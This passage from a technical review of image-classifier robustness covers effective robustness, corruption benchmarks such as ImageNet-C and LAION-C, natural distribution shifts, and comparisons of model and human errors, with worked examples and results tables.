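$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the original test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one. When a shifted set contains only some of the classes, $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the original test images from those classes.

Suppose the fitted line has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.5. A method that scores 80% on the original set has a logit of $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386$. The line gives $0.9 \times 1.386 - 0.5 = 0.748$, which converts back to 67.9%. If the method actually scores 68.5% on the shifted set, its effective robustness is 0.6 points. The table compares it with a baseline and with a second invented method:

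| Model | Original accuracy | Expected under shift | Actual under shift | Effective robustness | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.0% | 63.1% | 63.1% | 0 | – |
| Method P | 80.0% | 67.9% | 68.5% | +0.6 | +5.4 |
| Method Q | 70.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% | +3.5 | −3.1 |

Method P gains 5.4 points on the shifted images, but its higher accuracy on the original test set predicts nearly all of that gain. Method Q has much higher effective robustness but is less accurate than the baseline on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, shown in the last column, and say that a useful method should have positive effective and relative robustness.

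Someone choosing a classifier to install may care only about accuracy on the shifted images, and would then pick method P. Effective robustness matters to someone who wants to know why P did better, or whether its robustness training helped beyond ordinary gains in accuracy.

The measure depends on how well the line fits. For ImageNetV2, original accuracy explains practically all the variation between standard models ($r^2$ = 1.00). The fit is also close for ObjectNet and for single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust (0.95 each). It is looser for YTBB-Robust (0.83), whose classes don't match ImageNet's well.

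### What 204 models showed

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ready-made ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models include 78 with standard training, 86 with some robustness method and 30 trained on much more data. They excluded the standard models and computed the correlation between effective robustness on corruptions and on each natural test, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none.

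| Natural test | All corruptions, averaged | Brightness | Defocus blur | JPEG | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst frame | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.80 | −0.64 |
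| YTBB-Robust, worst frame | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.65 | −0.60 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The paper's main finding, that synthetic robustness at most weakly predicts natural robustness, fits ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A well. It fits less well for video, where the correlations with the corruption average are between 0.5 and 0.65.

Adversarially trained networks probably account for much of the pattern in the worst-frame rows. They handle JPEG compression relatively well and fog badly, and their predictions change little between neighbouring frames. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust's worst-frame test, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points. But adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary network on the same test, so they resemble method Q.

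Training on a corruption may not help with a natural shift, even when the two are highly correlated. Among the corruptions in the table, brightness has the highest correlation with ImageNetV2, yet a ResNet-50 trained with brightness changes had an effective robustness of −0.3 on that dataset, compared with −0.4 for its matching baseline.

There was also very little variation to explain on ImageNetV2. Four ordinary ResNet-50s in the testbed range from −0.8 to +0.3 points. AugMix is at −0.5, DeepAugment at +0.7 and the two together at −0.1, so most of these differences are no larger than those between ordinary networks. The correlation of 0.25 is therefore a rough figure. The lack of variation also supports the main finding, because DeepAugment with AugMix raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy on corruptions from 41.6% to 58.3% but barely changed its ImageNetV2 accuracy.

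Taori and colleagues found that only training on larger and more diverse data improved robustness on several natural shifts. The gains were small and uneven. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, several models trained on a billion Instagram images had about 1.5, and a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had −0.2. The most accurate model in the testbed, which also used 300 million extra images, scored 88.3% on ImageNet and 80.8% on ImageNetV2, where its expected accuracy was 79.7%. The extra data therefore closed about an eighth of the expected gap between the two test sets.

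The amount of training data does not seem to affect effective robustness. When Taori and colleagues trained models on a half, a quarter and as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet, accuracy fell but the models stayed on the line. Cutting the number of classes did not change effective robustness either. However, these experiments only shrink one dataset, so they do not test the effect of adding images from new sources.

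Corruption training usually does not help on natural distribution shifts, but single frames from YTBB-Robust were an exception. Training on JPEG compression raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on them by 6.3 points and gave it an effective robustness of 5.4. Training on a mixture of Gaussian noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG compression raised accuracy by 5.0 points. Taori and colleagues leave the reason open. Online video is often compressed and blurred, so the frames may contain some of the damage these networks had trained on. The set has only 2,530 images, and the same networks showed no consistent benefit on the other natural tests.

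### Renditions, blurred photographs and shop fronts

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues built four new test sets, partly to challenge an earlier version of Taori and colleagues' paper. These are some of their results for ResNet-50. The blur and ImageNet-R columns show error rates. The synthetic blur figure is the average over the four blurs in ImageNet-C.

| Training | mCE | Synthetic blur | Real blur | ImageNet-R |
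|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 65% | 58.7% | 63.9% |
| Adversarial training | 94.0 | 74% | 71.6% | 68.6% |
| Speckle noise | 68.3 | 62% | 56.9% | 62.1% |
| Images in the style of paintings | 69.3 | 61% | 56.7% | 58.5% |
| Pretraining on ten times more labelled data | 65.8 | 59% | 54.8% | 62.8% |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 54% | 54.4% | 58.9% |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 55% | 54.2% | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 53.6 | 45% | 51.7% | 53.2% |

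The synthetic blurs worked well for ranking models on blurred photographs. Every method that helped with synthetic blur also helped with real blur. Across the ten models in the paper's full comparison, the correlation between the two error rates is 0.87, or 0.94 without the adversarially trained network.

The synthetic results predicted the size of the gain less well. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered error by 20 points on synthetic blur but by only 7.0 on real blur, about a third as much. AugMix alone lowered it by 11 and 4.3 points. The real photographs may be blurred in other ways or to a different degree, and some may be hard for reasons unrelated to blur. With only 1,000 photographs, each error rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 1.8-point improvement from speckle noise could easily be chance.

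On ImageNet-R, DeepAugment with AugMix lowered error by 10.7 points, although clean error on the same 200 classes hardly changed (7.9% and 8.0%). Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to their testbed and confirmed that the augmentation helped on these renditions, measuring an effective robustness of 10.2 points for this network. Corruption robustness and ImageNet-R robustness had a correlation of only 0.35 across their models, but 0.76 among models with robustness methods other than adversarial training.

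PixMix also reduced error on ImageNet-R, but by less than on ImageNet-C. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues report that it lowered a ResNet-50's ImageNet-R error from 63.8% to 60.1%, or 3.7 points, compared with about 10.4 points on ImageNet-C. In the table above, AugMix gained 5.0 points on ImageNet-R from nearly the same baseline, although its gain in mCE was slightly smaller than PixMix's. These figures come from separate papers with different training, so they do not establish that AugMix is better on renditions, but they give a reason to doubt that PixMix's lead in its own ImageNet-C comparison extends to renditions.

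The results for shop fronts were much worse for augmentation. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on pictures taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a new camera system, then changed one factor at a time:

| Training | Same conditions | Old camera | 2017 | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.2% | 28.6% | 27.7% | 56.7% |
| Speckle noise | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.2% | 57.4% |
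| AugMix | 26.6% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 30.5% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 59.1% |

Error doubled on French shop fronts with every training method. Their architecture and design are different, and none of the augmentations imitates those differences. DeepAugment, the best single augmentation on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, had higher error than ordinary training on every test set. The old camera and the earlier year raised error only slightly, so augmentation had little room to reduce it.

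The clothing results show why robustness tests should control for ordinary accuracy. AugMix raised the average score under shift from 55.1 to 57.3 (higher is better), but it also raised the score on unshifted images from 77.6 to 80.4. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues found that such general improvements accounted for most of the gains under shift. Their data therefore do not validate synthetic benchmarks in general. A better summary is their statement elsewhere in the paper that no method helped consistently and that researchers should test on several shifts.

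### Photographs from real cameras

Blurry pictures from Flickr differ from ImageNet in more than their blur. A cleaner experiment photographs the same picture many times under controlled conditions. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, did this to make ImageNet-ES. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed each one with the room lights on and off, while varying three camera settings:

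- *ISO* is the sensor's sensitivity to light. A high value brightens the picture but adds noise.
- *Shutter speed* sets how long light reaches the sensor. A long exposure is brighter but blurs movement.
- *Aperture* is the size of the lens opening, which affects both brightness and how much of the scene is in focus.

The test set has 1,000 of the pictures. Each appears in 54 photographs with manual settings and 10 with automatic exposure.

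Baek and colleagues first fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in several ways and measured its accuracy on the same 200 classes of each test set:

| Added to random crops and flips | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Simple colour changes | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| Colour changes, DeepAugment and AugMix | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Camera photographs | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
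| All of the above | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

DeepAugment and AugMix gained more than 6 points on ImageNet-C but lost half a point on the camera photographs. Baek and colleagues conclude that these augmentations degrade performance on real perturbations.

Another experiment in the same paper contradicts this. Baek and colleagues tested the ResNet-50 that Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues had trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. It scored 61.4% on the photographs with manual settings, compared with 50.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With automatic exposure, the scores were 53.3% and 32.2%, respectively.

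The difference probably comes from the amount of training. The fine-tuned networks were trained on augmented versions of only 1,000 pictures, while the ready-made network was trained on all of ImageNet. A loss of half a point in one experiment is also weak evidence of harm. The ready-made comparison is flawed too, because the two networks were not trained the same way. Baek and colleagues also list the augmented network as trained on the larger ImageNet-21K, which would be an unfair advantage, but that is a separate method in the original paper, so the label is probably a mistake. Still, an 11-point gain is hard to attribute to these flaws alone, and it suggests that full training with these augmentations helps with real exposure problems.

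Training on camera photographs gained 6.2 points on ImageNet-ES but only 0.8 on ImageNet-C, so transfer from real to synthetic damage was weak in this experiment too. Part of the larger gain may be specific to the studio, because the training and test photographs came from the same room and equipment.

*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced a second set, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, which uses printed pictures instead of a screen, which gives off its own light, unlike most objects. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) reports that the second set has 192,000 test photographs under six lighting conditions, compared with 64,000 under two in the first.

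Printing turns out to matter a great deal. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, printed 20 of the pictures again at two sizes and photographed them with a wide view and zoomed in. Most of the small prints were about 2 cm wide, and the large ones were 13 cm. Their tables include the same two ResNet-50s. These are accuracies with automatic exposure:

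| Photographs | Ordinary ResNet-50 | With DeepAugment and AugMix | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES-Diverse, same 20 pictures | 11.7% | 26.0% | 14.3 |
| Small print, wide view | 20.0% | 64.3% | 44.3 |
| Small print, zoomed in | 30.0% | 61.0% | 31.0 |
| Large print, wide view | 70.0% | 71.0% | 1.0 |
| Large print, zoomed in | 71.3% | 71.7% | 0.3 |

The benefit of augmentation ranges from almost nothing to 44 points, depending on the size of the printed pictures. The augmented network did far better on the small prints, which had lost fine detail. The large prints were clear, and with automatic exposure the pictures had little damage, so augmentation made almost no difference. When Yuan and colleagues averaged over all the manual settings, many of which expose the picture badly, the augmented network led by about 8.5 points even on the large prints.

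With 20 pictures, each picture changes accuracy by 5 points, so the exact gains are uncertain. Yuan and colleagues also photographed four real objects (a model dog, a frog and two cars) under three kinds of lighting. Averaged over manual settings, accuracy was 26.7% for the ordinary network and 42.9% for the augmented one. The augmented network did better again, but four objects are too few to estimate the size of the effect elsewhere.

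Their main concern was a method called Lens, which picks the exposure that makes the classifier most confident. Averaged over twelve models, Lens beat automatic exposure by 49.0% to 28.4% on the released photographs, but lost by 52.3% to 53.9% in the setup closest to the original. Yuan and colleagues suspect, among other things, that the original camera set its exposure for the white page around the picture and left the picture too dark. Results from a benchmark that uses real cameras can therefore still depend on how the benchmark was set up.

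### Degradation, style and content

Mintun and colleagues suggest that gains on a synthetic corruption carry over to a real one when the two look alike. Sorting the natural tests by what changes in the picture allows a rough check of this.

Real blur, noise and bad exposure degrade an image, as ImageNet-C's corruptions do. Networks ranked similarly on synthetic and real blur, and the fully augmented ResNet-50 did better on camera photographs. Video frames may be degraded in the same way, but more mildly. Taori and colleagues' correlations for single frames are highest for blur and close to zero for fog, as expected if the frames are often blurred but seldom foggy.

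A new country or background changes the content of an image. AugMix and DeepAugment don't make a Mexican bakery look like a French one, and neither helped much on images from France. ObjectNet also changes the content, and Taori and colleagues found that DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on it. Even a large gain on ImageNet-C is poor evidence of robustness to shifts like these.

ImageNet-R is the most interesting case because its images, such as paintings, differ from ordinary photographs in style rather than quality. Training with speckle noise and training with painting-style images gave almost the same mCE (68.3 and 69.3) and lowered error on real blur by similar amounts (1.8 and 2.0 points). On ImageNet-R, however, the painting-style images lowered error by 5.4 points and speckle noise by only 1.8. Two methods with nearly equal benchmark scores can therefore differ threefold in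 their gains on a natural shift, and here the method whose training images looked like the test images did better.

Resemblance cannot be the whole explanation, though. Taori and colleagues found that one network with adversarial training and denoising layers was 5.7 points more accurate on ImageNet-R than its baseline, although its training images looked nothing like paintings. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues favour the explanation that ordinary networks depend too much on texture, so any training that disrupts texture will help. That would explain why AugMix, DeepAugment and the painting-style images all helped, but speckle noise also disrupts texture and helped little.

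It would be better to measure the resemblance than to judge it by eye. Mintun and colleagues' minimal sample distance requires a clean and a changed version of the same picture. ImageNet-R and the shop fronts have no such pairs, but ImageNet-ES does, because every photograph in it has a known original. Someone could compute the distance from each augmentation to each camera setting and check whether the closest augmentations give the largest gains.

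### Choosing corruptions that predict natural robustness

If resemblance matters, a benchmark with a better mix of corruptions might predict natural robustness better than ImageNet-C does. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) tested this in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* with 40 candidate corruptions, including rotations and colour changes as well as noise and blur.

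They first measured how far each pair of corruptions *overlaps*, meaning how much training on one helps with the other. They trained a ResNet-18 on each corruption and one on clean images only. For a network $m$, let $R^m_c$ be its accuracy on corruption $c$ divided by its clean accuracy. If $m_1$ trained on $c_1$ and $m_2$ on $c_2$, the overlap is

$$O = \max\left\{0,\; \frac12\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{\text{clean}}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{\text{clean}}_{c_2}} + \frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{\text{clean}}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{\text{clean}}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}$$

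Suppose the network trained on clean images keeps 40% of its accuracy on either corruption, and training on a corruption raises the figure for that corruption to 80%. If training on $c_1$ raises the figure for $c_2$ to 60%, it gives half the benefit of training on $c_2$ directly. If training on $c_2$ raises the figure for $c_1$ to only 50%, it gives a quarter of the benefit of direct training. The overlap is the average of these two fractions, 0.375.

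A clustering algorithm then grouped the 40 corruptions into six categories by their patterns of overlap. Five categories cover spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained damage and colour distortions, and the sixth is a mixture. To check these categories, Laugros and colleagues compared how much accuracy 21 ready-made networks lost on different corruptions. The average correlation between losses was 0.67 for two corruptions in the same category and 0.10 for two in different categories.

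Finally, they drew 1,000 random selections of corruptions for each of several recipes. For every selection, they correlated the 21 networks' average loss of accuracy on it with their loss on five natural test sets:

| Natural test | 6 corruptions from 2 categories | 6 from 6 categories | 18 from 6 categories | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
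| ImageNetV2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| ObjectNet | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Covering more categories helped even when the number of corruptions stayed at six, and adding more corruptions from each category helped further. Balance also mattered. When twelve corruptions were drawn from all six categories, the mean correlation fell from 0.74 for equal numbers in each category to 0.68 for the most uneven selections. Seven of ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions are noises or blurs, so it is not well balanced by this standard.

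Laugros and colleagues describe some selections as much more predictive than others. This description fits the results for ImageNet-R, where the correlation rises from 0.57 to 0.71. But the average improvement over ImageNet-C is only 0.05, and ImageNet-C has a higher correlation with ImageNetV2 and a slightly higher one with ObjectNet.

Laugros and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2, while Taori and colleagues found 0.25, but the two groups measured different things. Laugros and colleagues used the raw loss of accuracy, and better networks tend to lose less on both kinds of test. They describe their networks' clean accuracies as comparable, but the networks range from a ResNet-18 to a much larger ResNeXt trained on Instagram images, which score 69.8% and 84.2% on ImageNet in Taori and colleagues' testbed. Since clean accuracy almost completely determines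 accuracy on ImageNetV2, the losses could correlate highly without any special connection between corruptions and natural shift. Repeating the analysis with effective robustness instead of raw loss would show whether a balanced selection predicts anything that clean accuracy does not.

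## Testing models trained on web-scale images

Most of the networks described so far were trained only on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so researchers had some control over which corruptions appeared in the training images. Many current vision models are trained on hundreds of millions or even billions of web images, often from LAION, a family of public datasets of captioned images. Web collections like these include out-of-focus snapshots, grainy night shots and files that several websites have compressed in turn. Researchers who train on them therefore cannot fully follow Hendrycks and Dietterich's advice to keep the test corruptions out of training.

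A model trained on web-scale images may have learned from millions of pictures with damage similar to that in ImageNet-C, so a low error on the benchmark no longer shows that the model handles damage that was rare in its training data. Models trained on ImageNet differ only in degree, since ImageNet's photographs also come from the web and some are blurred or compressed.

*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) offers some evidence that training on corrupted images makes models more robust to corruption. It compares models trained on real images with models trained on computer-generated ones, which lack this corruption. Under shot noise, CLIP kept 65% of its clean accuracy, while a version trained on generated images kept 36%. Generated images also differ from photographs in many other ways, so exposure to noise may explain only part of the gap.

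### How LAION-C works

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) introduced a test set with distortions that should be rare even online. They chose 4,368 ImageNet validation pictures, 273 for each of 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair. They applied six distortions at five intensities to each picture, which gives 131,040 images.

| Distortion | What the program does | Intensity 1 | Intensity 5 |
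|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 4-pixel tiles | 28-pixel tiles |
| Glitched | Shifts random regions sideways and separates the colours | 4 regions, by 8% of the width | 20 regions, by 200% |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture as short, slanted line segments | 224 columns | 60 columns |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
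| Stickers | Pastes on small pieces of other pictures | 100 pieces | 1,200 pieces |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | By 50 steps | By 150–255 steps |

(The paper describes the Mosaic numbers both as the tile size and as the number of tiles per side. Only the tile size makes sense, because more tiles would preserve more detail.)

Li and colleagues set the highest intensity so that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer could only guess, which gives 6.25% accuracy with 16 classes. They tested 58 models, most of which choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. To convert those models' outputs to the 16 broad classes, they averaged the probabilities of the ImageNet classes within each broad class. Adding the probabilities would have favoured broad classes that contain many ImageNet classes.

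### Whether the distortions are unfamiliar

Li and colleagues use an image search, a comparison of difficulty and a measure of distance between image features to support their claim that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C.

A search of LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms easily found pictures with similar damage. This shows that LAION contains such pictures, but not how common they are. The search also provides little evidence about LAION-C's own distortions, some of which clearly resemble images found online, such as photo mosaics, collages and glitch art. The idea for the Glitched distortion came from public code for making glitch art.

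The argument from difficulty is that models that solve a test almost perfectly either generalize very well or have seen similar images before. If the same models score much lower on another test, its images are probably less familiar. The models scored much lower on LAION-C, and their scores varied more.

A distortion's difficulty is weak evidence that it is unfamiliar to a model. Li and colleagues set the highest intensity in LAION-C to be hard enough to reduce people or a model to guessing, whereas Mintun and colleagues matched ImageNet-C-bar to the difficulty of ImageNet-C. An image can also be hard to recognize because the distortion leaves little of it visible, and people averaged only 47.0% on LAION-C. An unfamiliar distortion can still be easy, as when one CLIP-based transformer scored 98.6% on Luminance Checkerboard.

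Models trained only on ImageNet could help separate the two explanations, because they have seen little of either kind of damage. If LAION-C were harder than ImageNet-C by the same amount for these models as for web-trained ones, the gap could be explained without familiarity. One ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9% on LAION-C, so the distortions are hard in their own right.

Another option is to compare images that people find equally hard. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, built a suitable scale from human results on 65 combinations of distortion and strength:

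$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_{d} - \bar{l}_{u}}{s_{u}}$$

Here $\bar{l}_{d}$ and $\bar{l}_{u}$ are people's average accuracies on distorted and undistorted images, converted to logits, and $s_{u}$ is the standard deviation for undistorted images. A score of −3 means that accuracy fell by three of these standard deviations. Xu and colleagues call this a measure of how out-of-distribution an image is for people. Because it measures difficulty, it cannot show what a model was trained on, but it could put ImageNet-C and LAION-C on the same scale. If web-trained models still did much worse on LAION-C images that people found no harder than ImageNet-C images, unfamiliarity would be a more convincing explanation.

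The feature distance is the best of the three kinds of evidence, because it compares the test images with LAION directly. Li and colleagues passed each set of images through a CLIP model and computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between the resulting features:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

$\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average features of the two sets, and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ describe how the features vary. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

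A distance between whole collections can miss rare matches. If one LAION picture in 100,000 were a photo mosaic, the mosaics would hardly affect the average, but a model trained on two billion pictures would have seen 20,000 of them. Mintun and colleagues used the closest augmentation rather than the average one for a similar reason. The distance also grows with the strength of the distortion and depends on which objects the pictures show. Measuring it for the undamaged pictures, and for both test sets at matched strengths, would make the comparison fairer.

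The six distortions in LAION-C are probably less common than those in ImageNet-C in the training data of web-trained models, but the evidence does not show that this data contains nothing like them.

### Whether the objects are still recognizable

Models could score low because the distortions had destroyed the objects. To test this, Li and colleagues took ViT-H, a large vision transformer pretrained on two billion LAION images, and trained it further on 336,000 ImageNet pictures with the six distortions. The table shows its accuracy before and after this training, along with the accuracy of people and of EVA-G, the best model on average. All figures are averages over the five intensities.

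| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | ViT-H | ViT-H after training on the distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
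| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mean | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 57.3% | 87.7% |

The higher scores after training show that most of the images still contain enough information to classify them, though not at every intensity. On Stickers at intensity 5, which cover about 92% of the object, accuracy rose only from 8.1% to 14.3%, while on the strongest Mosaic it rose from 14.7% to 47.7%. A low score on Stickers at that intensity is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks robustness.

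The size of the gain on Stickers is also uncertain. The paper gives an average of 24.6% before the extra training, but its results for each intensity imply 45%. For Geometric Shapes, it gives 64.4%, but the results for each intensity imply 12%. The figures for the other four distortions agree, so one of the tables probably contains an error.

### How people compared with the models

The human results in the table come from a laboratory study in which 19 participants each classified 600 distorted pictures (11,400 trials in total). Each picture appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the participant then had 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons. Participants practised on other distortions so that they wouldn't get used to the ones in the test. Each participant saw only two of the six distortions, so about six people saw each one, and the "best person" is not the same person throughout the table.

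Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best people. This holds on average, with EVA-G scoring 67.5% and the best people 55.2%. But EVA-G's lead comes entirely from Luminance Checkerboard, Geometric Shapes and Stickers. On the other three distortions, the best people averaged 64.0% and EVA-G 57.7%. EVA-02, a related model, averaged 63.3% on those three, nearly level with the best people. On the strongest version of Vertical Lines, people beat every model.

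Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2%, slightly better than the average person. Both are now old.

### What different mistakes add

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can fail on different images. Li and colleagues measured how far models and people fail on the same ones with *error consistency*, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced for comparing people and networks:

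$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the share of images on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose each is right on 60% of images. By chance, both would be right on 36% and both wrong on 16%, so $p_e$ is 52%. If $p_o$ is 64%, $\kappa$ is (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.25. A value of 1 would mean they fail on exactly the same images.

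On LAION-C, the values for models and people ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45. Li and colleagues infer that the models recognize objects differently from people. They suspect that some models use the background. When stickers hide nearly all of a fish, a few visible patches of water may be enough for a correct guess. Using the background this way raises the benchmark score but would fail on a fish in a market stall.

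The difference in accuracy alone explains some of the disagreement. On Geometric Shapes, EVA-G classified 81.0% of images correctly and the average person 34.3%. Even if EVA-G had been right on every image that people got right, $\kappa$ could not have exceeded 0.22. Low agreement is more informative when the model and the people are about equally accurate, as on Glitched.

LAION-C can't be used to measure how well people agree with each other, because only one person saw each image. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) confirms on an older set of distorted images that people agree more with each other than models do with people. It also finds that the margins of error are too wide to rank individual models reliably.

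Low agreement means that people who deploy a model can't reliably predict from their own intuition when it will fail. The model may fail to recognize an object that a person easily recognizes in a damaged picture, even if the model's average accuracy is higher.

### Familiarity or real generalization

Web-trained models may score well on ImageNet-C because their training data included many corrupted images, such as blurred pictures, or because large and varied data taught them features that still work under all kinds of corruption. The most careful experiments on this question used drawings and other renditions instead of corrupted images.

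In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP on ImageNet and about 200 million LAION images, then retrained it without the 8.3 million images that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet image did. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The expected score for an ImageNet-trained model with the same clean accuracy is about 14%, so close matches to the test images explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

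But many other drawings remained in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) found that renditions made up at least 6% of a similarly filtered dataset, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. When they trained CLIP on 57 million LAION images that a classifier had identified as natural, it did markedly worse on renditions. They conclude that web-scale training creates only an "illusion" of generalizing to new styles.

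These results are compatible. CLIP can apparently recognize a drawing of a dog without having seen a similar one, provided it has seen drawings of other things. Likewise, a model might recognize a blurred dog because it has learned from blurred cats and cars, which would be generalization to new objects but not to a new corruption. A direct test would be to remove blurred and noisy pictures from LAION and retrain CLIP. Removing JPEG damage would be almost impossible, because so many web photographs are JPEGs.

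Results on LAION-C partly support each explanation. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.66, which means that, ignoring ties, they ranked about 83% of model pairs in the same order. If good ImageNet-C scores came only from familiarity with its corruptions, we would not expect them to predict success on such different distortions. However, models that are better at recognizing objects in general should do better on both benchmarks.

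The results for EVA-G also fit the familiarity explanation. Its training involved filling in hidden parts of images, and about three quarters of its lead over ViT-H comes from Stickers and Geometric Shapes, which both cover up objects. A distortion can therefore be rare on the web but still resemble something in a model's training. The pattern is not consistent, though, since BEiT v2, which was trained in a similar way, scored 43.8% on Stickers but only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes.

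Factors other than the amount of training data also affect robustness. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on six kinds of altered image, including ImageNet-C. They measured the share of correctly classified images that each alteration caused a model to misclassify. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a fall of 3.2 percentage points in this rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a fall of 13.4 points. Larger models also tend to be trained on more data, so these figures do not cleanly separate the two effects. DINOv2, trained on a relatively small, curated collection, had the lowest rate.

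Results on LAION-C suggest that the best current models have improved at handling strange distortions as well as common ones, but their ImageNet-C scores probably overstate how well they would cope with a new kind of distortion.

### Current scores of large vision models

*DINOv3* (2025) compares leading vision models by keeping each one fixed and training a simple classifier on its output for ImageNet images. Lower scores are better in the ImageNet-C column, and the other columns show accuracy.

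| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 | 91.1% | 79.0% |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 | 92.2% | 80.2% |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 | 81.1% | 66.4% |
| AIMv2 | 87.9% | 29.5 | 82.3% | 69.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 | 92.2% | 78.6% |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 | 85.2% | 71.9% |

The table marks the ImageNet-C column only as "lower is better", so DINOv3's score could be an mCE, which would mean it misclassifies roughly 15% of corrupted images, or a plain error rate of about 20%. Either would be a large improvement over the best ResNet-50 described earlier, which was trained with DeepAugment and PRIME and had an mCE of 51.3. However, DINOv3's input images were also about twice as wide as the standard 224 pixels.

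The models' ranking depends on the test. DINOv2 does better than SigLIP 2 on ImageNet-C but is 12 points less accurate on ObjectNet. This is roughly what Taori and colleagues' results for older networks would suggest.

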